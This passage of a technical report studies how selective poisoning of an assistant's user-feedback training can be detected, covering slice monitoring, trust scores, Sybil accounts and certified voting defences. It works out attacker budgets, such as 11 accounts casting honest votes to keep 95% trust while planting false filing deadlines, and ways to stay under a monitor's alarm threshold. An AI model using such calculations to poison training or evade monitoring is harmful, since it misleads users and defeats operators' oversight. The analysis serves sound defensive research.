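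### When an attack cuts across the categories

The operator's categories may not match the kind of request the attack targets. In the attack on a safety classifier described earlier, 18 submissions were enough to make the classifier block every request in HTML format, whatever its subject. If the operator sorts requests by subject and 1% of the requests on each subject are in HTML, this attack raises the blocking rate in every category by only 1 percentage point. The overall average rises by the same amount, so sorting by subject makes the attack no easier to detect.

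The operator can sort the same answers in several ways, for example by subject, by format and by language. This increases the number of tests but not the number of answers reviewers have to check. Giobergia and de Alfaro (2024), in *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts*, monitored every combination of recorded attributes that covered at least 1% of the training data, such as women under 36 who work in the private sector. In the UCI Adult census records, this gave 192,099 overlapping subgroups. Their method compares each subgroup's accuracy in a recent period with its accuracy in a reference period, and raises an alarm if any difference exceeds five standard errors. If the errors follow a normal distribution, chance alone would produce such a difference in about one unchanged subgroup in 1.7 million.

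The researchers tested the method by flipping the correct labels in one randomly chosen subgroup at a time. The method missed 15% of these changes and raised a false alarm in under 2% of trials without a change. Most detectors that watched only overall accuracy missed between 25% and 46% of the changes. In a second test, the researchers blurred photographs of people in one subgroup, and the method missed 2% of the changes. The alarms also roughly identified which subgroup had been altered. In one example, the altered subgroup ranked 17th, and many of the groups ranked above it were smaller groups within it.

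Small subgroups remained difficult to monitor. Each period in the census test contained about 4,000 labelled records, so a subgroup with 1% of the data had about 41. We calculate from the paper's formula that accuracy in such a group would have to fall from 90% to below 45% to set off the alarm.

### Letting software find the slices

The census method can only separate requests by attributes that have been recorded. If nobody had recorded company size, the questions affected by an attack on small companies would be spread across every category. According to *BehaviorBox* (2025), early methods for finding groups of inputs on which a model performs poorly had the same limitation, while later ones search the numerical representations that a model has learned.

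*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the task as finding a group whose error rate exceeds the overall rate by a set margin and whose members are similar enough for people to interpret. The search needs labelled data that the model hasn't trained on, because a large model fits its training data almost perfectly. This matters even more after poisoning, because the model has learned to reproduce the attacker's labels, so the attacked slice would look free of errors on the training data.

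Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, compared the main methods on four image sets with known weak groups, such as land birds photographed over water. For each weak group, they took the discovered slice that matched it best and counted how many of that slice's ten most typical images belonged to the group. The table gives the average percentages for one type of model that all the methods could analyse.

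| Method | How it finds slices | Birds | Faces | Cats and dogs | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | Groups images with similar content and similar mistakes | 72% | 63% | 70% | 44% |
| GEORGE | Clusters the model's representations within each class | 22% | 49% | 83% | 17% |
| HiBug2 | Describes images by attributes and tests combinations of them | 20% | 55% | 60% | 50% |
| Spotlight | Looks for dense regions where the model has a high loss | 5% | 0% | 20% | 5% |
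| CB-SLICE | Groups mistakes by the visual features the model misjudged | 78% | 92% | 82% | 95% |

These scores are optimistic, because the researchers used the known answers to pick the best match. An operator would get a list of slices, up to 20 from some of these methods, without knowing which one mattered. The ten most typical images in a slice also match the weak group more often than the rest do. Only 17% of all the images in Domino's matching bird slices belonged to the weak group. CB-SLICE did best, but it works only on models that first predict human-labeled features, such as a bird's size, and then use them to predict the class, which an ordinary chat assistant doesn't do. The weak groups in these tests came from unbalanced training data, not from poisoning.

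Discovery methods also find slices where a model is weak, but an operator needs to know where it has got worse. Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, looked for such declines in an agent that fixes software faults. They grouped 500 test tasks by how the agent worked on them and whether it succeeded. When they replaced Claude 4.5 Sonnet with the stronger Claude 4.5 Opus, average success rose from 71.4% to 76.8%, but 7 of the 52 slices got worse, with no attacker involved. The slices held 5 to 16 tasks each, and one extra failure was enough to count as a decline, so some of the seven may be due to chance. Ordinary updates will therefore produce many apparent declines for an operator to investigate.

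### Finding enough answers in rare slices

If reviewers check 2,000 answers at random, about two will come from a category that makes up 0.1% of traffic. Stratified sampling avoids this by taking the same number of answers from each category.

Software must first sort the requests, and even a small rate of sorting errors can put many wrong requests in a rare category. Suppose the software recognises 90% of legal questions and wrongly labels 1% of other requests as legal. If legal questions are 1% of traffic, fewer than half of the requests labelled "legal" are really legal. A 40-point rise in the system's error rate on legal questions then looks like a rise of about 19 points. Reviewers can correct this by discarding the mislabelled requests, but they have to open about 42 requests to find 20 legal ones.

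Some categories get fewer than 20 requests a week. For these the operator can write a fixed test set, for example 200 questions per category with known answers, and test every new version of the system on it before release. The questions stay the same, so changes in what users ask can't affect the result. Writing 20,000 questions for 100 categories is a large job, but the operator does it only once, apart from updating answers when, say, the law changes.

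A fixed test set can also miss an attack. A representative set of 200 legal questions might contain only ten about filing deadlines, so the narrow attack on deadlines described earlier would add only four wrong answers. An attacker who knows the test questions could also rate similar ones honestly. In the experiments on safety classifiers, harmless examples close to the target kept the damage narrow, and honest ratings might keep the answers to the test questions correct in the same way, so the operator should keep the set private.

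### Ratings the attacker cannot reach

A monitor that relies on users' thumbs up and thumbs down can fail however well the operator chooses the slices. Earlier we calculated that 4,000 extra thumbs up would hide the attack on legal questions in the overall average. Hiding it within the legal slice takes the same number, but all of them must be on legal questions. That slice normally gets about 1,000 ratings a week, so the extra votes would raise its total fivefold, which an operator could easily notice. But thumbs up for false deadlines also help teach the model those deadlines, so the same votes would both hide the damage and add to it.

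Paid reviewers avoid this problem if the attacker has no influence over them, even if they aren't very accurate. If they overlook half of all wrong answers, the error rate they report rises from 5% to 25% instead of from 10% to 50%, which is still easy to detect. A second language model could check answers more cheaply, but if it learns from the same user ratings, it may learn to accept the same false deadlines. The software that sorts requests also needs to be protected from the attacker's influence, because an attacker who could retrain it might move the affected questions into a different category.

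Real outcomes can mislead too, even without an attacker. In the hospital case, a warning may prompt staff to arrange a follow-up appointment that keeps the patient from returning, so a correct warning looks like a false one. Feng and colleagues correct for this by weighting each patient based on the probability of receiving that treatment. In their simulations, a monitor without this correction was sometimes the fastest and sometimes among the slowest.

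### Slow attacks on the baseline

An operator who keeps updating μ₀ lets an attacker change the monitor's standard. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues studied this in *Antidote* (2009), in software that watches a large computer network for unusual surges of traffic. In the experiments, described in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), the detector learned each week what was normal from the previous week's traffic, after discarding everything it had flagged. The attacker wanted to flood one route later without setting off an alarm, so the attack was selective.

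In the simple version, the attacker sent useless extra traffic along that route for one week. When this raised average traffic by 10%, the share of floods that the detector missed rose from 3.67% to 28%. In the slow version, called Boiling Frog, the attacker started with a little extra traffic and sent more each week. The detector accepted most of this traffic as normal and learned from it, so it tolerated more the following week. When the extra traffic grew by 5% or 15% a week, the detector missed many more floods within a few weeks. Growth of 1% or 2% a week took much longer to have this effect but was harder to notice.

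The same thing can happen to the chart for legal questions. Suppose an attack raises the error rate by 1 point a week, and the operator sets μ₀ to the average of the last four weeks. Leaving chance aside, the number of wrong answers in each week's sample exceeds μ₀ by only 0.5, which is less than the allowance of 1. The running total therefore stays at zero while the error rate climbs from 10% to 50% over 40 weeks. If the operator had frozen μ₀ at 2, the alarm would have gone off in week 13, at an error rate of 23%.

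Harmless changes can also raise the total when the baseline is frozen. If users start asking harder legal questions, the total will keep growing until someone investigates. The operator can then reset μ₀, but only after reviewers confirm that the change is harmless. Running an archived version of the assistant on the same questions helps distinguish harder questions from an attack, since harder questions should affect both versions. The archived version must come from before the attack, and it will gradually go out of date.

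Researchers have also tried to make the baseline harder to move. In an earlier study that Huang, Joseph and colleagues summarise, a simple detector calculated its baseline from all past data. The number of poisoned examples an attacker needed then grew exponentially with the size of the shift, but the detector adapted more slowly to normal changes. The Antidote defence replaced the detector's measure of variation with one based on medians, which a few extreme values affect little, and this substantially reduced the influence of the extra traffic. Like the data filters, such methods can fail when poisoned data outnumbers clean data in the attacked slice.

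### What 2,000 ratings a week can buy

At three minutes each, 2,000 reviews take 100 hours, or the weekly work of about three people. We compared five ways of using these reviews for 100 equal-sized slices, each with a normal error rate of 10%. The table gives the average wait for an alarm, in weeks. A long wait is good in the first column of figures, which shows false alarms, and bad in the other two. For the methods that use slices, those two columns count only alarms in the attacked slice.

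| Use of the 2,000 ratings | No attack | Errors rise to 25% in one slice | Errors rise to 50% in one slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One average over all requests | 20 | 13 | 7 |
| 200 answers from each of 10 slices, in rotation | 19 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 20 answers from every slice, judged one week at a time | 25 | 10 | 1.2 |
| 20 answers from every slice, with CUSUM charts | 18 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 10 answers from every slice, then 100 more from each of the 10 worst | 22 | 2 | 1 |

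An alarm in the average is less useful than the table suggests, because it doesn't identify the slice to look at. The last method does best because it uses half of the budget on slices that looked suspicious in the first sample. Its alarm depends only on the 100 new answers, so picking the worst slices doesn't create extra false alarms. Muse and colleagues similarly run a few tasks from each slice on the new version and use the agent's behaviour to decide which slices to test more fully. This approach found the worsened slices sooner than testing in random order did.

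These figures leave out ordinary drift within slices, which would force the operator to set higher limits. They also assume that every slice gets enough requests and that the attack fits exactly into one slice.

### Has anyone tested this against an attack?

No published study seems to have tried continuous slice monitoring against selective poisoning. Giobergia and de Alfaro's experiment comes close, because flipping the correct labels in one subgroup raises the error rate there as an attack would. But they didn't change the model, and they chose the subgroups at random, whereas an attacker could choose one that the monitor covers badly. *Localize-and-Detect* tested poisoned language models task by task, but in a single audit rather than by monitoring live traffic.

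In Jagielski and colleagues' experiments with one poisoned example for each clean one, target damage in the worst-hit clusters ranged from 2.9 to 61.6 points. If a monitor's slices matched the attack, a chart like the one above, with 20 reviewed answers a week, would usually detect damage of 61.6 points within a week or two. Damage of 2.9 points is below the chart's allowance of 5 points, so an alarm would depend on chance.

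An attacker who knew the settings could stay near that allowance. If the attack raised the error rate on legal questions from 10% to 15%, the chart would take about 28 weeks on average to trigger an alarm. The attacker could also target a small part of the category, such as filing deadlines, where results from the rest of the category would hide even severe damage. A realistic experiment would therefore have to let the attacker choose the target after seeing the operator's categories.

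## Can the people who send the feedback be checked instead?

Slice monitoring finds damage after a model has learned from bad feedback. An operator can also try to keep that feedback out of training by tracking each contributor's reliability and ignoring or discounting feedback from those with a poor record. This can work well against people who are wrong about many things, but a selective attacker gives bad feedback on only a few kinds of request and may have a better record than many honest users.

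### What a trust score measures

Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues (2020), in *Some people aren't worth listening to*, describe a simple trust score for a company whose staff correct the labels that a classifier gives to documents:

trust score = number of the user's labels that match the classifier's / number of labels the user has given

The classifier then learns only from users whose score is above a fixed cutoff or above the team's average. Other systems use the score as a weight, so a vote from someone with a score of 0.9 counts as nine tenths of a vote.

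The researchers simulated teams of five users who labelled news articles or newsgroup messages. In the newsgroup test, one user who answered at random barely affected a classifier that used everyone's labels. One "confused" user, who consistently mistook some subjects for others, did much more harm. Ignoring users with below-average scores undid all of this harm on the news articles and part of it on the newsgroup messages. A confused user resembles a selective attacker but is far easier to spot, since the one in the newsgroup test was wrong about two of the four subjects.

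### Why 95 out of 100 is a good score

Suppose one of the attacker's accounts rates 100 of the weekly assistant's answers. It rates five legal answers falsely and the other 95 answers honestly, so its trust score is 95%. An honest user who clicks the wrong button one time in ten scores about 90%.

Weighting votes by these scores slightly helps the attacker. If legal questions receive 200 false votes and 100 honest votes from careless users, the false votes make up 67% of the total without weights and 68% with them. The detector that caught fake film raters would not help much either, because it flagged accounts whose ratings were odd overall.

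Scoring each slice separately does expose the account, which has 0 out of 5 on legal questions. The careless user would score that low only once in 100,000 times. But somebody who knows no law and guesses has a 3% chance of getting all five wrong, so the operator can't be sure the account is hostile.

Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, use a formula that allows for thin evidence. Their system, Cairn, pools the ratings that AI agents give to tools, data sources and other agents. If we leave out the ageing of old ratings, something with g good ratings out of n scores:

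score = c · (g + 1)/(n + 2) + (1 − c) · ½, where c = n/(n + 3)

If we apply the formula to people instead of tools, the attacker's account scores 0.93 overall and 0.28 on legal questions. If the attacker spreads the false votes over more accounts, with one legal vote each, every account scores 0.46 on legal questions, which is hard to tell from the 0.5 that a newcomer with no ratings gets.

All these scores need something to compare the votes with. Most users of an assistant rate answers that nobody else has seen, so there are no other votes to use. Paid reviewers could supply the comparison, but if they check 2,000 of 100,000 rated answers, there is a 90% chance that they check none of the account's five false votes. Lockhart and colleagues compare votes with the classifier's own output, and they suspect that its early mistakes sometimes made it treat reliable users as unreliable for the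 rest of the trial. A successful attack would make this worse, because once the assistant has learned the false deadlines, the attacker's account agrees with it on all 100 answers, while an honest user who corrects the five false ones scores 95%.

### Attackers who treat people differently

Researchers who study reputation systems have known about this kind of attacker for two decades. In *A trust evaluation framework in distributed networks*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2006) studied wireless networks whose devices relay each other's messages and must decide which devices to trust. In a conflicting-behaviour attack, a device serves one group well and another badly. The two groups then report opposite things about it, and each group's honest reports look false to the other. A system that distrusts whoever disagrees with the majority may therefore distrust the victims.

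*On the Trust and Trust Modelling for the Future Fully-Connected Digital World* (2021) uses "discrimination" as another name for this attack. *Trust Management in the Internet of Everything* (Buhnova, 2022) describes discriminatory attacks in similar terms and distinguishes them from on-off attacks, in which the attacker alternates between good and bad behaviour over time.

Many defences deal with changes over time. Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu (2005), in *TrustGuard*, calculate trust from a contributor's current record R and past record H:

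trust = α·R + β·H + γ·(R − H)

The operator gives γ a high value when the record is getting worse and a low one when it is improving, so an account loses trust quickly and regains it slowly. With α = 0.2, β = 0.8 and, for a falling record, γ = 1, the trust of an account with a perfect history drops from 1 to 0.4 if it starts giving false answers half the time. If it is wrong on only 5% of answers, its trust drops to 0.94, close to the 0.95 of an account that has always been wrong on 5%. A selective attacker therefore loses little trust, because the formula responds to changes in the average and the attacker hardly changes it.

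Forgetting old ratings faster also helps against on-off attacks, because past good behaviour counts for less and less. In Cairn, a rating loses half its weight every three days. Chard and colleagues simulated agents that gave correct answers for a while and then only wrong ones, and the system detected 95% of them before the simulation ended. But forgetting leaves even less evidence in each slice. If someone rated five legal answers a week, spread evenly, their ratings at Cairn's rate of forgetting would together carry the weight of only about three new ones at any time.

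Buhnova notes that trust depends on context, which is the argument for giving each person a separate score for each category of request. But the operator must choose the categories, and an attack spread across several of them escapes detection, as it does in slice monitoring.

### Checking the pattern of someone's ratings

Abasıkeleş-Turgut (2026), in *IPEK*, tested a defence against selective liars in a simulated network of 150 vehicles that warn each other of hazards. In one version of the attack, the attackers honestly reported minor problems such as potholes but denied that serious hazards existed. Each vehicle that saw a hazard rated the vehicles that had reported on it, and a central authority combined the ratings and excluded vehicles with low trust. During serious events, the attackers also rated honest vehicles 0 and each other 1.

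The defence penalises lies about important events more heavily. If a vehicle with a trust of 0.8 lies once about a severe hazard in a critical place, its trust drops to 0.27, and it then needs 43 correct reports about minor events to recover. This works if the designer knows which events attackers will lie about. When attackers lied and gave false ratings at regular intervals, whatever the event, the extra penalty made them slightly harder to tell from honest vehicles.

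A separate check looks at how each vehicle rates others:

1. For each rated vehicle, take the median of the ratings it received in that round.
2. For each rater, calculate d, the average distance between its ratings and those medians.
3. Move the rater's credibility halfway from its old value towards 1 − d/0.5, or towards 0 if that is negative.

Suppose an honest vehicle rates ten others and differs from the median by 0.8 on only one of them, because it caught that vehicle lying. Its average difference, d, is 0.08, and its credibility moves towards 0.84. A colluding attacker that differs by 0.8 on eight of the ten has a d of 0.64, and its credibility moves towards 0.

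When about a quarter of the vehicles were hostile, the full defence excluded 90% of the attackers that targeted serious hazards and 8% of the honest vehicles. Without the credibility check, it excluded 60% of these attackers and 43% of the honest vehicles. Across all the attacks tested with up to 25% attackers, the full defence had a false positive rate of 0.9% to 15.5%, compared with 7.8% to 49.7% and 26.0% to 41.4% for two older methods. But it took 178 to 445 seconds on average to exclude an attacker, while one of the older methods took 126 to 207.

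The same check would probably miss the attack on the weekly assistant if the operator applied it to all subjects together. An account that differs from the reference by 0.8 on five answers out of 100 has a d of 0.04, so its credibility moves towards 0.92, which is higher than the value for the honest vehicle that caught a liar. The simulated attackers were easier to catch because, when they lied, they lied about every vehicle they judged. To get a similar result, the assistant's operator would have to calculate d for legal questions alone.

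### When dishonest raters outnumber honest ones

The vehicle defence broke down when attackers who also gave false ratings made up more than about a third of all vehicles. The medians then often came from attackers, so honest raters appeared to deviate. In the worst case, when about 40% of vehicles were attackers that lied at every opportunity, the system excluded virtually all the honest vehicles and only 5% of the attackers. The defence still worked with 40% attackers when they lied about hazards but rated other vehicles honestly.

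Small groups of witnesses may explain why the limit was a third and not a half. The check can calculate a median from as few as three ratings of a vehicle. If a third of all vehicles are hostile and three random ones rate a target, there is a 26% chance that at least two of the three are hostile.

Chard and colleagues found a similar collapse in Cairn, which pools ratings without checking the raters against each other. They simulated dishonest agents that gave all other agents the lowest rating. While the dishonest agents were a minority, the system wrongly flagged almost no honest agents. As their number approached that of the honest agents, it flagged nearly all the honest ones.

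A filter on contributors can fail with far fewer attackers than that. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, simulated the system that the social network X uses to attach notes to misleading posts. Volunteers rate proposed notes, and an algorithm publishes those that people with differing views find helpful. The algorithm also removes raters who often disagree with its decisions. This filter stopped working once about 12% of raters marked down every helpful note, and the algorithm then published no helpful notes. In the selective version of the attack, raters marked down only helpful notes with a particular political slant, and 5% to 20% of raters were enough to suppress them.

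### A majority on one subject is cheap

The weekly assistant gets 100,000 genuine ratings a week, of which 1,000 concern legal questions and perhaps 50 concern filing deadlines. An attacker who wants to outnumber the genuine ratings needs 100,001 false ones across all subjects, 1,001 on legal questions, or 51 on filing deadlines.

To keep every account's trust score at 95%, the attacker must cast 95 honest votes from each account for every five false ones. The attack on legal questions then takes 201 accounts and 20,100 votes, which would raise the week's total votes by a fifth. The attack on filing deadlines takes 11 accounts and 1,100 votes, a rise of about 1%. The honest votes take little effort, since a script could copy the ratings that most people would give.

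One person can run all 11 accounts. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, and neither of the 2026 studies tested it. Abasıkeleş-Turgut excludes fake identities from the simulation, and Chard and colleagues name them as a remaining threat. Srivatsa and colleagues accept feedback only with proof that a real transaction took place, which stops people from inventing transactions. That requirement would hardly slow down the assistant's attacker, who can ask a question and rate the genuine answer.

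An attacker whose account loses its good standing can easily leave and rejoin under a new identity, which Buhnova calls whitewashing. An operator can make whitewashing less attractive by giving new accounts little weight, but then honest newcomers also have little influence, and a patient attacker can open accounts months ahead.

Limiting how many votes count per account in each slice would help more. If the operator counted only one vote on legal questions per account each week, and most genuine users cast no more than one, the attack on legal questions would need 1,001 accounts instead of 201. The attack on filing deadlines would need 51 instead of 11, which one person could still manage. Checks such as requiring a payment card to open an account would make both attacks more expensive.

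### What carries over to training a model

These results come from reputation systems, which score each vehicle, agent or note using ratings of that same target. A language model has no separate score for each subject and can generalise from one subject to another, so honest ratings on related legal questions might partly protect the answers about deadlines. The limits of 12%, a third and a half depend on how each system combines ratings, so they are a poor guide to how many false votes a language model can withstand.

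The experiment with false headlines showed that an attacker doesn't need an overall majority. That result is consistent with the idea that the majority within a slice matters, but we can't tell from it how many opposing votes on the same subject would have prevented the damage.

Checking contributors also depends on a reference. Any method that judges contributors by their agreement with each other can wrongly mark honest people as unreliable once attackers supply most of the ratings it compares, whatever the system later does with the feedback.

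An assistant's operator has an advantage over these systems because it can keep scoring a distrusted user's votes without training on them, so evidence about that user keeps coming in. In one of Cairn's tests, agents avoided any agent with a low score, so they stopped collecting evidence about it. Detection then fell from 1.00 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

### Honest people who disagree

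A lawyer might rate 100 answers, agree with most people on 95 and mark down five popular but mistaken answers about the law. A speaker of a dialect might object to five answers that others find harmless. If raters are checked against the majority's opinion, both have the same record as the attacker, with 95% agreement overall and 0 out of 5 in one slice. A filter that removes them would do selective harm too, because the assistant would stop learning from the people who know most about that slice or are most affected by it.

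In simulations by Truong and colleagues, the algorithm left more than 80% of helpful notes unpublished when raters varied widely in how readily they called a note helpful, even though every rater was honest.

*NUTMEG* (2025) presents a method meant to separate sincere disagreement from careless or random answers by estimating a correct label for each group of annotators instead of one for everybody. Its estimates of individual annotators' competence correlated well with their true competence (0.81). But some items had too few annotators from the minority to show whether a disagreement was real, and accuracy on the minority's labels fell by 4.22% on average as the share of junk annotations rose from 0 to 25%. The junk in this test was noise, and attackers who posed as members of the minority and all gave the same answer would be harder to separate from real members.

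Honest users who disagree with the reference may also outnumber the attacker's accounts. Suppose 200 genuine users each rate five legal answers in a week, and 20 of them sincerely disagree with the reference on all five. If the attacker uses 11 accounts to target answers about filing deadlines, a rule that removes every account scoring 0 out of 5 against the reference removes 31 accounts, 20 of them honest.

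The operator can instead treat a low score in one slice as a reason to check the answers. Reviewing all 155 answers that these 31 accounts rated would take just under eight hours, at three minutes each. A reviewer who knows the law could tell the lawyer's corrections from the attacker's false deadlines, because a filing deadline is either right or wrong. Whether an answer offends speakers of a dialect is a matter of judgement, and reviewers who don't speak it may side with the majority.

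## What does theory say about how far selective attacks can be stopped?

Data filters and checks on contributors both tend to fail once false labels outnumber honest ones in the attacked slice. Theorists have proved that no learning algorithm can avoid this for some kinds of learner, and for others they have worked out how much poisoned data a defence can tolerate.

### One hundred examples against one group

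Jagielski and colleagues prove an impossibility theorem for the locally dependent models described earlier, which assign each group whichever of two labels is more common among its own examples. If a training set of n examples comes from k separate groups, there is always a group for which an attacker needs at most n/k poisoned examples to leave the learner with no better than an even chance of keeping its original answer.

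With n = 100,000 examples and k = 1,000 groups, this is 100 examples, or 0.1% of the training set. The groups average 100 examples, so the smallest has at most 100. The attacker adds a second copy of that group's examples with every label reversed. The learner cannot tell which labelling is true, because the same attack would have produced the same training set if the reversed labels had been the true ones. One more poisoned example puts the reversed labels in the majority for that group.

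The attack needs fewer poisoned examples when the groups differ in size. If the smallest group makes up 0.01% of the data, or about ten examples in 100,000, fewer than 20 poisoned examples are enough with a probability above 99%. Larger groups require more in proportion to their size, as legal questions did compared with filing deadlines. In this model, a poisoned example therefore does as much harm in an indiscriminate attack as in a selective one.

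Jagielski and colleagues describe two ways around the theorem. First, neural networks don't classify each group entirely separately, and in the experiments no group's accuracy fell to zero even with two poisoned examples for every clean one. Second, the theorem covers only defences that work without human help. People can show which labelling is true by checking a varied set of validation examples, but, as with any trusted test set, the examples have to include the attacked group.

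### The cost of sharing information between groups

A learner that uses one group's data to decide about another also lets poison spread between them. In an extreme example from Hu, Peale and Shen's *Multigroup Robustness* (2024), half of all people have the label 0, half have the label 1, and the learner must give everyone the same answer. The training labels are almost evenly split, so a few false ones can switch the answer for everyone. Overall accuracy stays near 50%, but half the people go from a right answer to a wrong one.

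Training a separate model for each group would prevent this, but each model would learn from less data, and training so many models is impractical when there are many overlapping groups. Hu and colleagues instead correct a shared model after training. They find a group whose average prediction differs from its average label by more than an allowance, ε, shift that group's predictions slightly, and repeat until no such group remains. In tests on US census data, false labels among white men biased ordinary models' predictions for white women and for Black men and women. The corrected models showed little bias and were about as accurate.

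This correction protects a group from poison elsewhere in the data, but not from poison in its own labels, because it pulls each group's predictions towards the recorded labels, whether true or false. Hu and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, any useful learner with this kind of protection must match the average label in each group. The method therefore limits collateral damage to other groups, which a selective attacker already wants to keep low.

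The guarantee is also weak for small groups, because ε applies to the whole population. If ε is 1 percentage point and a group makes up 1% of the population, the group's average prediction could move from 0 to 1 without exceeding ε. A smaller ε would give more protection, but the amount of data the proof requires grows at least as fast as 1/ε⁴.

### Attacks on a single input

Another line of theory studies instance-targeted poisoning, in which the attacker knows one future input, such as their own loan application, and tries to make the learner get it wrong. The learner doesn't know which input this is. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues, 2022) lets the attacker replace a share η of the training set. It defines the error as the chance of drawing an input that the attacker could make the learner get wrong with poison designed for it.

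The lowest error a learner can achieve depends on how flexible its set of possible rules is. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, d, the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Straight lines on a map can divide three suitably placed points in all eight ways but never four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. Rules that can label each of 1,000 groups independently have a VC dimension of 1,000.

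If some rule in the set is always right, the best achievable error is proportional to dη. With 1,000 equal groups and η = 0.1%, dη is 1, so roughly every input is vulnerable. This agrees with the impossibility theorem, since an attacker who can replace 100 of 100,000 examples can take over any one group of 100.

The attacker does better when no rule is always right. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) showed that the best learner's error then exceeds the best rule's by about √(dη), ignoring logarithmic factors. When dη is 1%, √(dη) is 10%.

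We can work out a comparable limit for indiscriminate poisoning, where the attacker must choose one poisoned training set for all inputs. The learner picks the rule with the fewest errors on that set. Replacing a share η of the examples raises the best rule's error on the training set by at most η, and the learner's rule does at least as well there. The learner's rule can have an error at most η higher on the clean data than on the poisoned set. With enough data, its error is therefore at most about 2η above the best rule's, however large d is.

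| Attack | If some rule is always right | If no rule is always right | Example with η = 0.01% and d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate | At most about 2η | At most about 2η above the best rule | 0.02% in both cases |
| One chosen input | About dη | About √(dη) above the best rule | 1% and 10% |

The rows measure different things because an indiscriminate attacker must spread one budget over all inputs, while the second row allows a new budget for each input. In the example with 1,000 groups, an attacker who replaces 100 examples can reverse only about two groups at once, or 0.2% of requests, but can choose which two. An attack on a slice lies between these cases because the attacker knows which part of the traffic the inputs will come from, but not the exact inputs.

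The rates leave out constants, which can be large. When dη is 1%, Chornomaz and colleagues prove a lower bound of 0.3% on the excess error and an upper bound above 100%. The formulas therefore show how the danger grows with η and d, but an operator can't use them to calculate how many false ratings a particular assistant can withstand.

### Why randomness helps

The rate for one chosen input, in the third column of the table, holds only for a learner that makes some random choices. Hanneke and colleagues proved that an attack can raise the error of a deterministic learner, which always produces the same result from the same data, to at least twice the best possible error. Both papers use coin tosses to explain this.

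Suppose a learner sees the records of 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and must predict one more. Without an attack, it will be wrong half the time. The attacker knows how the next toss will land and may alter 1% of the records. A deterministic learner might predict whichever side came up more often. That side's lead is usually less than 200, so the attacker can usually reverse it by altering 100 records, each of which shifts the lead by two. We calculate that the attacker can make this learner wrong about 98% of the time.

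Now suppose the learner picks 100 records at random and predicts the majority among them. The attacker can no longer determine the answer, because only about one of these records has been altered, which raises the error rate from 50% to about 58%.

An attacker who knew which 100 records the learner would pick could alter exactly those. Chornomaz and colleagues show how to avoid this. The learner calculates the probability that a random sample would favour heads, draws a random number between 0 and 1, and predicts heads if the number is below that probability. In the example, poisoning raises the probability from 50% to 58%. Even an attacker who sees the random number can change the prediction only if the number falls between 0.50 and 0.58, which happens 8% of the time.

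For more complicated problems, their learner picks one of many rules at random, with better odds for rules that make few training errors. A little poison changes each rule's probability only slightly. Defending against indiscriminate attacks doesn't require this randomness, since a deterministic learner already achieves the 2η limit.

### Counting the votes that poison could change

Hanneke and colleagues reach the best rate for the case with a perfect rule by splitting the training data, training a model on each part and letting the models vote. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, had already used this idea to certify individual predictions. A certificate here is a number of poisoned examples that provably cannot change the prediction. Their method has three steps:

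1. Assign each training example to one of many parts, using a formula that depends only on the example's own content.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Have all the models vote on each new input, and return the answer with the most votes.

Adding or removing one example affects one part, and so at most one vote. In the worst case, the vote moves from the winner to the runner-up and narrows the gap by two. The certificate is therefore:

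certificate = (winner's votes − runner-up's votes − t) / 2, rounded down

Here t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Suppose 1,000 models vote 600 to 400. If 100 votes change sides, the vote is tied at 500 each. The prediction therefore stays the same after up to 100 added or removed examples if the original winner wins ties, and up to 99 if it doesn't. Altering an existing example counts as one removal and one addition, so the corresponding limits for alterations are 50 and 49.

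The operator doesn't need clean data to calculate this. If the training set already contains 99 added examples and the vote is 600 to 400, the answer would have been the same without them. But the certificate guarantees only that the added examples didn't change the answer, which may have been wrong anyway.

Using more models allows larger certificates, up to half the number of models, but leaves each model less data to learn from. Levine and Feizi's results show this trade-off. The last column gives the number of additions or removals at which half of all test images were still certified and correctly classified.

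| Images | Training examples | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

A certificate for nine examples covers far fewer than the roughly 180 that Jagielski and colleagues added to attack a cluster of CIFAR-10 images. The vote might still withstand 180, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

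The figures are much better if the attacker can change only labels, because every model can then learn from all the images, and only the labels have to be divided among the models. With 1,000 models, Levine and Feizi reached 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a median certificate of 392 changed labels. Users who vote on an assistant's answers are in a similar position to this attacker, except that they also write the questions.

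Later work improved the voting and the models. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) added a second round of voting between the two leading answers, which raised the share of certified correct predictions by up to 3 to 4 percentage points. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) trained each model on more varied versions of its images. This roughly doubled the amount of poison the vote could tolerate on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on traffic signs, with similar accuracy.

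All these certificates treat each input separately, as if the attacker could use the whole poisoning budget against it. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that this makes them loose for indiscriminate attacks. They may be tighter for an attack on one slice of inputs, because the same poisoned examples can work against every input in the slice.

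### Margins on rare slices

Voting probably protects rare slices least. Suppose the operator divides 100,000 examples among 1,000 models, so each model learns from about 100. A slice that makes up 0.1% of the data has 100 examples, and only about 95 models will receive any of them. If those models answer correctly and the others guess between two answers, the vote will be about 548 to 452, which gives a certificate of about 48. On a common slice where 95% of the models are right, the certificate is about 450.

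Using fewer models doesn't solve the problem. With 50 models, each would receive about two examples from the rare slice, but no vote among 50 models can tolerate more than 25 poisoned examples.

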